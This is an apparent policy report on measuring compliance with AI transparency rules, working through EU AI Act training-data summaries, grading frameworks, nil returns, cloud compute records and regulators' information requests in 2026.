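The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Scores ranged from 14 to 95, with IBM at the top. With so few companies, a single one can noticeably change the average, which would be 36 without IBM. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

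The fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and scored a different group of companies. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to provide, so at least part of the decline seems real.

The researchers chose the 13 companies in the index, so they can calculate an exact average without knowing how many other developers exist. But the average describes only those 13. It excludes ten of the companies they contacted and the many smaller providers that the EU's rules cover.

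Even for the 13 companies, the index doesn't measure compliance with a law. Its indicators include the developer's organisation chart and the water used in training, and no score separates companies that comply from those that don't. Each company also appears only once, so if it has eight covered models, the index can't show whether the other seven have reports.

### Adding a pass mark to the compliance rate

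Suppose the law covers exactly 50 models, and 30 of them have a summary. Four possible tests give these results:

| Test | Summaries that pass | Share of the 30 summaries | Share of the 50 covered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | 30 | 100% | 60% |
| Every required field is filled in | 20 | 67% | 40% |
| It scores at least 60% | 15 | 50% | 30% |
| It scores at least 80% | 6 | 20% | 12% |

Only the last column is a compliance rate. The column before it measures the quality of published summaries, and the two can move in opposite directions. If ten more models get summaries and three of those score at least 60%, the share of summaries that pass falls from 50% to 45% (18 of 40), but the compliance rate rises from 30% to 36% (18 of 50 covered models). If providers instead took down ten of the 15 failing summaries, the share of summaries that pass would rise to 75% (15 of 20), but the compliance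 rate would stay at 30%.

The first results could have led someone who saw only the scores to conclude that transparency was good. The four labelled summaries had an average transparency score of 88%, but the same search found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, which later covered 64 summaries, also leaves out models without one. The Lab lists those it considers missing in a separate table on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page.

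When coverage is uncertain, a report that fails the pass mark should count as missing. In the earlier example, 30 of the 40 certainly covered models had reports, as did six of the 30 uncertain ones. If 18 of the reports on certainly covered models and two of the reports on uncertain ones reach the pass mark, the certain-only rate falls from 75% to 45%, the weighted rate from 60% to 35%, and the bounds from 47–78% to 26–48%.

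### How far to trust the scores

A researcher's score isn't a legal finding, so researchers should report "the share of covered models whose summary scored at least 60%" instead of calling the rest illegal. An empty required field is stronger evidence of a breach than a low clarity score, because the European Commission describes its summary template as a "common minimal baseline".

The framework also scores some things the law doesn't require. Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory so that providers get credit for disclosing more. One metric, with a weight of 20, is whether the provider lists more crawled websites than the template requires. A summary that meets every requirement can therefore lose points. Anyone using the framework to measure compliance should calculate a second score without the optional questions.

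#### Where to put the pass mark

The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, but Blankvoort and colleagues point out that the Commission hasn't explained how to judge whether a summary is detailed enough. The Lab describes summaries that score 60–75% as somewhat transparent and useful, and those just below 60% as neither. This makes 60% a natural pass mark, though it has no legal status.

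If a summary has to reach the pass mark for both transparency and usefulness, four of the first five summaries pass at 60%, three at 75% and one at 90%. The measurer should publish results for several pass marks and check which conclusions hold at all of them. In the invented example, fewer than a third of covered models have an adequate summary whether the mark is 60% or 80%.

#### Whether the weights matter

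The index weights every item equally, which is also a choice. A company gets the same credit for disclosing its water use as for naming its main public datasets. The Lab instead set its weights by discussing how important each piece of information was, and acknowledges that this is subjective.

Scores can be tested by checking whether different weights would change the result, and the Lab's own documents describe two methods to compare. The paper describes the overall score as the average of the section scores, but the Lab's methodology page defines it as total points divided by the maximum. The published figures match the second method. Averaging the sections would cut SmolLM3's usefulness score from 86% to 70%, and its grade from B+ to C+, mostly because its zero for synthetic data would count as much as any other section. Bielik's score would rise from 71% to 83%, above SmolLM3's.

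The five summaries rank in the same order for transparency under both methods, so that ranking is fairly robust. The difference in usefulness between SmolLM3 and Bielik does not deserve much weight.

#### When graders disagree

One person scored the first five summaries, and a second checked the scores with them. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence of what two people working separately would have decided. AI Accountability Lab's *Updates from Providers!* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's response showed that parts of the template might be open to other interpretations.

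Ideally, two people would grade every summary independently and publish how often they agree. If each passes 15 of the 30 summaries in the invented example, but they agree on only 13 of those, then 13 summaries pass with both graders and 17 with at least one. The compliance rate is therefore between 26% and 34%. Clearer instructions would narrow this range. In *Recommendations*, AI Accountability Lab asks the AI Office to publish a guide to what each field should contain.

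#### Writing to the checklist

Providers may also learn to write reports that score well. The Swiss AI Initiative has told the Lab it wants to use the assessment to improve its summary. This is good if the assessment rewards information that readers need, but much less so if it rewards presentation. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. They conclude that scores depend considerably on companies' effort.

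Changing the questions regularly makes them harder to game but makes scores harder to compare from one year to the next. The measurer can link the two sets of scores by scoring one year's reports with both the old and the new questions.

#### False statements

The most serious weakness is that a false statement can score well. The Lab assumes that everything in a summary is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. If a provider crawled the web but says it didn't, most of the 46 metrics on scraped data don't apply, and the provider can score 100% for the section, which is more than an honest provider would get for describing its crawler vaguely.

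Changing the scoring weights can't show whether a report is accurate. The measurer should mark accuracy as untested unless there is outside evidence, such as a website's records of visits from the provider's crawler. An official check may not establish accuracy either. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the AI Office can verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but won't check whether particular works were in the training data. Copyright holders will have to prove that in national courts.

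## What regulators can do to establish who must report

Courts and many regulators can order a company to hand over evidence. Regulators and legislators can also widen the group of companies that must reply. With these powers, they can reduce null compliance in ways that outsiders can't.

### Nil returns

The cheapest tool is probably the nil return, a company's formal statement that it has nothing to report. Suppose a regulator knows of 40 companies with enough computing power to train a covered model. Twelve report one and 28 stay silent, so the compliance rate is between 30% (12 of 40) and 100% (12 of 12). If the law required all 40 to reply, and 20 of the silent companies sent a nil return, only eight would remain in doubt. The rate would then be at least 60% (12 of 20), if the nil returns were true.

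Those eight companies would also have broken the duty to reply, so the regulator could pursue them without first proving that they had trained a covered model. A company that wanted to hide a model would have to lie in writing, which is riskier than not filing.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed a limited way to establish who must report. Under the draft rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email BIS every quarter if it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a very large computing cluster within six months. BIS would then send the company questions about topics such as security and safety testing, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

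A company with nothing to report would send an "affirmation of no applicable activities", but only for the seven quarters after a quarter in which it had reported something. A company that reported a training run in April 2025 and had nothing further to report would send affirmations from July 2025 to January 2027. A company that had never reported anything would send nothing, whether it was far below the threshold or hiding a run above it. The affirmations would have shown BIS when known developers stopped having activities to report, but would not have revealed developers it didn't already know about.

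One passage in the introduction to the rule seems to go further, and would require "covered U.S. persons" with nothing to report to affirm this each quarter. The rule's definition of that term includes every American citizen, so a literal reading would have required hundreds of millions of emails. BIS obviously didn't intend this, but a rule that requires nil returns does have to define who must send them. The definition has to include every company that might be covered without burdening thousands that never could be.

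Regulators could base that boundary on ownership of computing clusters. BIS proposed a trigger of a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a quarter of that size would need about four months, which is still feasible, so a regulator seeking nil returns should set the cutoff lower than BIS did. The regulator would also need to include companies that rent their chips instead of owning them.

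BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, a wide range given that in January 2024 it had sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning models above those thresholds. If nine companies had filed under the new rule, BIS's estimate would have been consistent with any compliance rate from 60% to 100%.

BIS expected respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Most of that time would presumably go to answering the detailed questions, since an affirmation is only a short email. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

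### Registration before release

A government can also make registration a condition of release. China has done this since August 2023 for generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of services that have completed the process, and there were more than 300 by the end of 2024.

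A register doesn't give a compliance rate, however long it is, because it lists only those that filed. New York's planned list of frontier developers will have the same limit. Growth in a register doesn't necessarily show better compliance either, since the number of services may also have grown.

The register also lists services instead of models. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed can use a simpler local registration process, and a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to file it. Dividing the number of entries by the estimated number of large Chinese models would therefore be meaningless.

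New York City's inventory of the AI tools its own agencies use has a similar weakness, because the agencies report the tools themselves. After a state audit discussed this reliance on self-reporting, a spokesperson for the city's technology office said its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). That count doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

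Registration makes compliance easier to check from outside. Chinese apps are supposed to display the name and filing number of the model they use. The register doesn't show how many apps need a filing, but a measurer could draw a random sample of AI apps from Chinese app stores, work out which of them need one, and count how many of those display a valid number. If 120 apps in the sample need a valid number and 102 display one, the compliance rate for apps in those stores is about 85%.

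China's assessment makes providers wait and requires officials to examine every application. It also covers politically sensitive content. A register meant only to count models could be much simpler, listing each model's name, release date and compute figure.

### Matching filings with cloud companies' records

Cloud companies keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI computing and rates these records as usable today.

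To illustrate matching, suppose cloud companies must name every customer that uses more than 7 million H100-hours in a year. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold. They name 25 customers, 12 of which have already notified the regulator of a covered model. The regulator writes to the other 13. Nine show that they used the hours for serving users or for many smaller training runs, and the other four had trained a covered model without reporting it. Of the 16 named customers that trained a covered model, 12 reported it, a compliance rate of 75%.

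The regulator can use the records only to decide whom to ask, because heavy use of chips doesn't prove that a customer trained a large model. Software can help by classifying what the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Even at 95% accuracy, many flags will be false if training is rare. For example, if 50 of 1,000 large computing jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will flag about 95 jobs, half of them wrongly.

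Matching also fails if a customer splits its work. A developer that uses 3 million chip-hours at each of three cloud companies stays below the reporting cutoff at all of them, although its total is 9 million. Ansari describes how the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could look like 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. The regulator can guard against this by adding up each customer's use across all cloud companies, but only if those companies verify who their customers are. Otherwise a developer could split the work among several subsidiaries.

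Cloud records do not cover companies that own their data centres, including some of the largest developers. The Joint Research Centre's study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggests a database of large clusters and their owners, who may have trained a covered model. The study also warns that the AI Act may not authorise regulators to obtain data from cloud companies or make them check customers' identities, and that cloud companies may resist to protect their clients' confidentiality.

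### Binding information requests

Regulators can question a company once they have its name. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a provider and fine it for refusing or giving a false answer. The AI Office began using this power in August 2026. BIS's authority came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the government issue subpoenas, inspect records and take sworn testimony.

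Each request takes the regulator and the company some time, so it helps to know which requests would be most informative. In the earlier example of 100 candidate models, 30 might or might not have been covered. Six of those had reports and 24 didn't, and the compliance rate was between 47% and 78%. If the regulator asks about the 24 models without reports and learns that 12 are covered, the range shrinks to 58–62%. If it asks about the six with reports and learns that three are covered, the range only shrinks to 49–77%. Asking about the 24 takes four times as many requests, but it narrows the range more per request.

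The main limit, which also applied to BIS's survey, is that a regulator can't write to a company it has never heard of.

### Random inspection

Regulators usually inspect the companies they suspect most. This is a good way to catch violators but a poor way to estimate how many there are, because the companies they inspect are not typical.

A regulator can estimate how many companies have failed to report by checking a random sample of those that filed nothing. Suppose 200 companies on a candidate list have filed nothing. The regulator examines the computing records of 50, chosen at random, and finds that five should have reported a model. The best estimate is that 20 of the 200 should have reported, and the true number is probably between about 7 and 44. The range is wide, but it does not depend on guesses about anyone's training compute. The US tax authority also audits some randomly chosen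 returns to estimate noncompliance.

Most of these inspections will find nothing wrong, which makes them hard to justify to the companies and to whoever pays for them. If the rules cover only a few models, the regulator may do better to examine them all. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends setting the EU threshold so that it captures only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A regulator could check all of them, though it would still have to look for any it had missed among the companies that reported nothing.

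### Complaints and whistleblowers

Employees may know about a model that appears on no public list. *Training Compute Thresholds* therefore recommends protected channels through which staff at AI developers and cloud companies can report violations. One well-documented tip could reveal a model that no search would have found and add it to the denominator of the compliance rate.

The number of complaints is a bad measure of how many violations occur. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, the law on hiring tools whose missing audits gave *Null Compliance* its name. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department had received very few complaints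 and had not checked whether its system for receiving them worked.

The auditors made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. If the same share of real complaints was lost, the department received only one in four. Adjusting the complaint count for these losses still wouldn't give the number of violations, because most job applicants can't tell that a tool scored them or that its audit is missing.

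AI regulators could copy the use of test calls, which are cheap. A regulator could have someone submit an invented tip about an unreported model, then check whether it reaches an investigator.

### How much a regulator misses

The Comptroller's auditors also rechecked the published bias audits of 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. They found at least 17 potential problems, while the department had found one. The problems included doubts about the independence of the people who carried out the bias audits and about the data they used.

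If all 17 are real violations and include the one the department found, the department detected 1 in 17, or about 6%. If the department's finding was a separate one, the rate is 1 in 18, which is hardly different. The other uncertainties matter more:

- The 17 are potential violations. If only eight are real, and the department's finding is one of them, its detection rate is 12.5%.
- The auditors may have missed some problems too. If they found 80% of them, there were about 21, and the department detected about 5%.
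- One company can have several problems, so the figures don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies in the sample came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. The 6% therefore measures how well the department noticed defects in audits it could read. It doesn't measure how well the department finds employers that published nothing, because the sample included none. There are probably many such employers, since Gerchick et al. (2025) found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

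The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to investigate all the potential violations or to study why it received so few complaints. Its position is hard to assess because an agency that detects 6% of problems will rarely see evidence of widespread non-compliance, and without a full investigation nobody can tell how many of the 17 potential violations are real.

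### Estimating violations and detection together

A regulator's records show detected violations, which depend on two unknown quantities:

> Share of cases with a detected violation = violation rate × detection rate

If inspectors find violations at 12% of companies, 12% may be in violation with the inspectors catching them all, or 60% may be in violation with the inspectors catching a fifth of them. In *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), the economist Jonathan Feinstein set out a way to estimate the violation rate and the detection rate together. He applied it to inspections of nuclear power plants and to tax audits.

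The method uses two equations. One gives the probability that a company is in violation, based on features such as its size. The other gives the probability that an inspector detects an existing violation, based on factors such as the inspector's experience or the time available. Multiplying the two gives the probability of a detected violation in each case. A computer then searches for the versions of the equations that together best fit the data on which cases had detected violations.

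A regulator can learn much about undetected violations by comparing inspectors. Suppose it assigns companies to two inspectors at random, and inspector A finds violations in 30% of cases and inspector B in 15%. Random assignment means that both saw similar companies, so B must be half as good as A at detecting violations. If neither inspector reports violations that don't exist, at least 30% of the companies must be in violation.

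The exact violation rate is harder to determine. It could be 30%, with A catching every violation and B catching half, or 60%, with A catching half and B a quarter. Feinstein's method distinguishes between such possibilities by assuming a particular mathematical form for each equation, and a different form can give a different answer. The data alone may not show which form is right.

A more direct solution is to have a better-equipped team recheck some cases. If the team finds 20 violations where A found 12, A's detection rate is 60%. Dividing the 30% rate A found by 0.6 gives an overall violation rate of 50%, so B's detection rate is 30%. This still assumes that the second team misses nothing.

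The Comptroller's review of the 32 companies was a recheck of this kind, but it was too small to give a precise detection rate. The department had found 1 of 17 possible problems, or about 6%. If it found three problems in another batch of bias audits, that rate would imply about 50 in the batch. But even if all 17 earlier problems were real, finding 1 of them is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 29%, so the true number in the new batch could be as low as 10 or several times higher than 50.

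AI regulators will have the same difficulty because they supervise only a few dozen providers, which is too few to fit two equations reliably. Rechecking a random selection of files therefore seems more useful than the full statistical model.

### Finding training runs that nobody declared

These measures work best when the regulator already knows that a company might have trained a large model. Finding a training run that a developer has deliberately hidden is much harder. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none of them can independently verify by technical means that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

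The review's ratings show how much of the technology exists:

| Method | What a regulator could learn | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours used by each customer | Usable now | Doesn't cover companies' own data centres |
| Power monitoring | Where large computing sites are and how busy they are | Usable now, for coarse detection | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
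| Physical inspection | What hardware is on site | Usable now | Takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind an account | Near-term | Customers can spread work across providers and countries |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Which computations produced a model | Needs research | No protocol that is both efficient and provably secure |

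Power monitoring is better at finding data centres than at finding training runs. On the assumptions used above, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a run lasting three months would need about 4.5 megawatts. That is about 2% of the power used by a 200-megawatt data centre, so the electricity meter would show nothing unusual.

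Chip meters would address the problem more directly. The H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but its makers designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Even on the faster schedule, a regulator that started in late 2026 couldn't rely on them until about 2032.

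The regulator can also use a model's performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A high benchmark score is only a reason to ask for records, because the developer may just be efficient. The regulator can't use this method on models that a company doesn't release.

The study concludes that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements. That seems right for a company that owns its data centre and never releases the model, because a regulator today would have to rely mostly on an inspection or a whistleblower. Verification is more feasible for a developer that rents from a major cloud company or sells a strong model, because both leave evidence that a regulator with the legal power could obtain.

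Developers might eventually avoid large data centres. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. By the usual formula, a model of that size would have to train on about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so this isn't yet a practical way to hide a covered systemic-risk model. But if the technique works for much larger models, lists of big clusters will become a less reliable guide to who could have trained a covered model.

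## A full case: the EU's training-data summaries in 2026

Training summaries are much easier to check than hidden training runs, because the summaries have to be public and most of the models are too. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group that grades the summaries, also publishes the names of models that it thinks should have a summary but don't, so anyone can recount them.

The August figures below come from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures from a copy of its website.

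| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | – | – |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% (39 of 59) |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% (80 of 126) |

The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the apparent rate fell because the list of missing models grew even faster.

The August rate was probably too high, so the lower December rate doesn't show that compliance got worse. Of the 46 models listed in December as missing summaries, more than 20 were already out by August, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, all released in 2025. The equivalent August list had only 20 models, so it must have left some of these out, unless providers have since withdrawn summaries.

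### Checking the release dates

The Lab's August count of missing models left out those with a 2027 deadline, which are models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Its list of summaries found doesn't exclude these models, and in December it included 12 Microsoft models that appear to be older than the cutoff: Phi-1, Phi-1.5, Phi-2, Phi-3, Phi-3.5 Vision, Phi-MoE, Phi-4, Phi-4 Mini, Phi-4 Multimodal, Phi-4 Reasoning, Magma-8B and MAI-DS-R1. The lists don't include release dates, but Microsoft introduced the Phi series in 2023 and Phi-4 in December 2024.

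Without these 12, the December rate is 60% (68 of 114). They also exaggerate the growth since August. The Lab had not yet graded 11 of them in December, whereas in August it had graded all but one of the summaries it had found. So at least ten of the 41 extra summaries are probably for models that don't need one until 2027.

Other entries, such as SmolLM3-3B, may also be too old. Removing one more model from the found list lowers the rate by about 0.4 points, and removing one from the missing list raises it by about 0.5, so a few mistakes won't change the rate much.

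Two models on the missing list, GPT-OSS and Claude Opus 4.1, came out on 5 August 2025, three days after the cutoff. Opus 4.1 was an update to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. If Anthropic made the update without a new large pre-training run, the summary for Opus 4.1 may not be due until August 2027.

If a model has a summary, the measurer can usually find the date the model reached the EU there, because the template has a field for it. Models without a summary need a separate search, and a launch announcement may not give that date.

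### Are all the missing models general-purpose?

The Lab calls its list of missing models preliminary, and five of the models on it may be too specialised to need a summary. Four are Google models for robotics (Gemini Robotics 1.5 and three versions of Gemini Robotics ER), and the fifth is Almawave's Velvet 2B Speech. Excluding all five would raise the rate from 60% to 62% (68 of 109).

Training compute could also rule out some small models. If the "2B" in Velvet 2B Speech and Velvet 2B 1.5 means two billion parameters, each would need more than 8 trillion training tokens to exceed the EU's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP. That is possible, but the measurer should check the token counts before accusing Almawave of failing to publish a summary.

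### GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol

OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the AI Accountability Lab found none for GPT-5.6 Sol in August or December. The December list also marks GPT-5.6 Terra as missing. In August the Lab wrote that it didn't know why a provider would publish a summary for only one of these models.

There are at least three possibilities:

- Each model came from its own large pre-training run. OpenAI then has three models and one summary, and two summaries are missing.
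- All three came from one pre-training run. Under the European Commission's guidelines they are then a single model, which has a summary. But that summary should name every version it covers, and OpenAI may owe an update or a separate summary if later training used different data.
- OpenAI trained one of them to imitate another. They could then be separate models even though they are closely related, and each would need its own summary.

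Outsiders can't tell whether Sol and Luna are one model or two without knowing how OpenAI trained them. The Lab acknowledges that Sol might not need its own summary if Luna is its base model. It still plans to treat such cases as separate models, partly because it thinks both pose systemic risk. That isn't a good reason, because posing systemic risk gives a model extra duties but doesn't make it a separate model.

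Treating the three as one model would raise the overall rate by only one point, to 61% (68 of 112), but it would raise OpenAI's rate from 64% (7 of 11) to 78% (7 of 9). Anyone comparing companies therefore has to decide whether to count them as one model or three.

Other model families raise similar problems. The missing list has four versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, which might share a pre-training run. The found list counts documents, some of which cover more than one model, such as a single entry for all of Midjourney's image and video models.

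Google labels its summaries with broad categories such as "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", so they might cover some of the 14 Google models on the missing list. But only DiffusionGemma seems, from its name, to belong to either family. Most of the others are Flash, robotics, image or video models. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and the Lab found that these often differ in important ways.

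### The rate by provider

The December lists include 32 providers. Of these, 28 (88%) have at least one summary, but only 19 (59%) have a summary for every model the Lab thinks needs one. Four providers have none: IBM, Writer, Almawave and ServiceNow.

| Provider | Found | Missing | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | 71% |
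| Google | 2 | 14 | 13% |
| Black Forest Labs | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| IBM | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| The other 25 | 36 | 11 | 77% |

Google alone accounts for 30% of the missing summaries. Without the 12 older models, Microsoft would have 8 of 9, or 89%.

IBM and Writer are surprising because they had the two highest scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. AI21 Labs, which came third, appears on neither of the Lab's lists. A company can evidently disclose a lot to researchers without publishing the document the EU requires. The Lab may also have missed these companies' summaries.

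### Companies on neither list

In August the Lab found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, and the Lab named seven other Chinese companies that had recently released models. By December, two of the seven, DeepSeek and Tencent, had a summary on the Lab's list. ByteDance, which the August post hadn't mentioned, had four.

The remaining five were Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei. None of them is on the December list of missing summaries either. A rate for Chinese providers calculated from the December lists would therefore be 100% (8 of 8), which is misleading.

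Counting one model without a summary from each of the five companies would lower the Chinese rate to 62% (8 of 13) and the overall rate from 60% to 57% (68 of 119). Counting three from each would lower the two rates to 35% (8 of 23) and 53% (68 of 129). Either way, the share of providers with at least one summary would fall from 88% to 76% (28 of 37).

Before adding any of these models, the measurer needs to know:

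1. whether the company supplies the model in the EU, for example through an app, an API or downloadable weights;
2. whether its terms clearly exclude the EU, which could make another company responsible for the summary;
3. when the model first reached the EU market;
4. whether it meets the test for a general-purpose model;
5. whether a search in Chinese turns up a summary.

Open-weight models are the easiest to check, because a copy on an international hosting site is good evidence that people in the EU can get the model. Open-source providers must still publish a summary. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would be a sensible one to check first. The Lab cites reports that it is comparable with larger American models, so it is unlikely to be exempt as too small or too specialised.

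The table below shows how each change affects the December rate. From the third row onward, each change is made separately to the 114 models in the second row.

| Count | With a summary | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 80 | 126 | 63% |
| Remove 12 older Microsoft models | 68 | 114 | 60% |
| Treat the three GPT-5.6 models as one | 68 | 112 | 61% |
| Remove five possibly narrow models | 68 | 109 | 62% |
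| Add one model for each of five Chinese companies | 68 | 119 | 57% |
| Add three models for each of them | 68 | 129 | 53% |

Making both of the changes that raise the rate gives 64% (68 of 107). A statement of the result could read:

By 2 December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found training summaries for 68 of the 114 listed models that appear to need one under Article 53 of the EU AI Act (60%). This count treats each entry on the Lab's lists as one model and excludes 12 Microsoft models that appear to predate August 2025. Plausible changes to the list put the rate between 53% and 64%.

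This range isn't a strict bound, because the lists could also lack models from companies that nobody has thought to check.

### Hidden and late summaries

Some of the 46 missing summaries may exist, because the Lab describes summaries as very difficult to find. It found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summary pages more or less by accident, and OpenAI's summaries were on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

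If the Lab's search found only 90% of the summaries that exist, there would be about eight more, and the rate would be 67% (76 of 114). A second list could help test whether the search missed any. One independent dataset, *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, covers Google, Meta and Microsoft. All the models it mentions, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, are also on the Lab's list. That is mildly reassuring, but it provides little evidence about summaries from less famous companies.

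A summary that is hard to find may also break the rules on where providers must post it, which Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* describes. The Lab's lists don't show how many of the 80 summaries follow those rules. The Lab recommends that providers mention the summary wherever they describe the model, such as in the README file of the model's repository.

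Many summaries also appeared late. After Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the advocacy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were ignoring the template, and quoted the model card's brief description of the model's training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any summaries. According to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an AI Office official said the same month that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including through the summary.

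At least six summaries on the December list therefore seem to have missed their deadline: those for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and the three sizes of Ministral 3. These models came out in November or December 2025, and the January search found nothing from Mistral. Unless the early searches overlooked these summaries, at most 62 of the 114 models (54%) had one on time. The true figure could be much lower, since nobody has published a launch-day check for the others.

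### What the grades add

By December the Lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. Of the 16 still ungraded, 11 were for older Microsoft models, which are not in the count of 114. The ranges in the last column show the results if none or all of the other five pass.

| Test | Summaries that pass | Share of the 64 graded | Share of the 114 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C+ or better for transparency | 39 | 61% | 34–39% |
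| C+ or better for both transparency and usefulness | 19 | 30% | 17–21% |
| B or better for both | 10 | 16% | 9–13% |

No graded summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI gets at least a C+ for both. The highest grades went to smaller or publicly minded projects such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France. Nearly all the summaries in January came from providers like these, so the lower average since then mostly reflects other kinds of providers joining the list and isn't evidence that the early publishers got worse.

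The August post describes what the weaker summaries lack. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version, so website owners can't check whether that version contains their pages. The template asks which internet domains the provider crawled, but according to the Lab, no provider had named specific sites. Mistral and some others also didn't name their crawlers, which makes it harder for websites to block the crawlers.

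If the Lab read them correctly, every August summary from a provider that crawled the web itself would therefore fail a strict checklist. The 17–21% in the table comes from more lenient grading, under which a summary can get a C+ with a required field missing. But the Lab also takes off points for leaving out optional information, so neither figure is the share of models that comply with the law.

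### The AI Office's information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Accounts disagree about when it sent them and how many companies it asked about summaries.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late for the first requests, because on 26 August *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a spokesman saying that more than 30 companies had received them.

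The later date, 29 August, may come from a LinkedIn post. That day was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, posted about enforcing the AI Act that weekend.

The number of requests matters more for measuring compliance. Mondaq and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* both report more than 30 requests about copyright and training data alone.

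The Commission's own statements suggest a smaller number. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it had contacted more than 30 companies "in two main areas", as quoted in Italian in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about 10 companies had received questions about security and about 20 about copyright and training data. These add up to roughly 30, so "more than 30" is almost certainly the total, and about 20 is the better figure for the companies asked about their training data.

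Even 20 is many more than the four providers without any summary on the Lab's December lists. Some of the 20 have probably published since August, and others may be companies the Lab has never listed. In an extreme case, if 16 of them still owed a summary and were missing from the Lab's lists, the share of providers with at least one summary would be 58% (28 of 48) instead of 88%.

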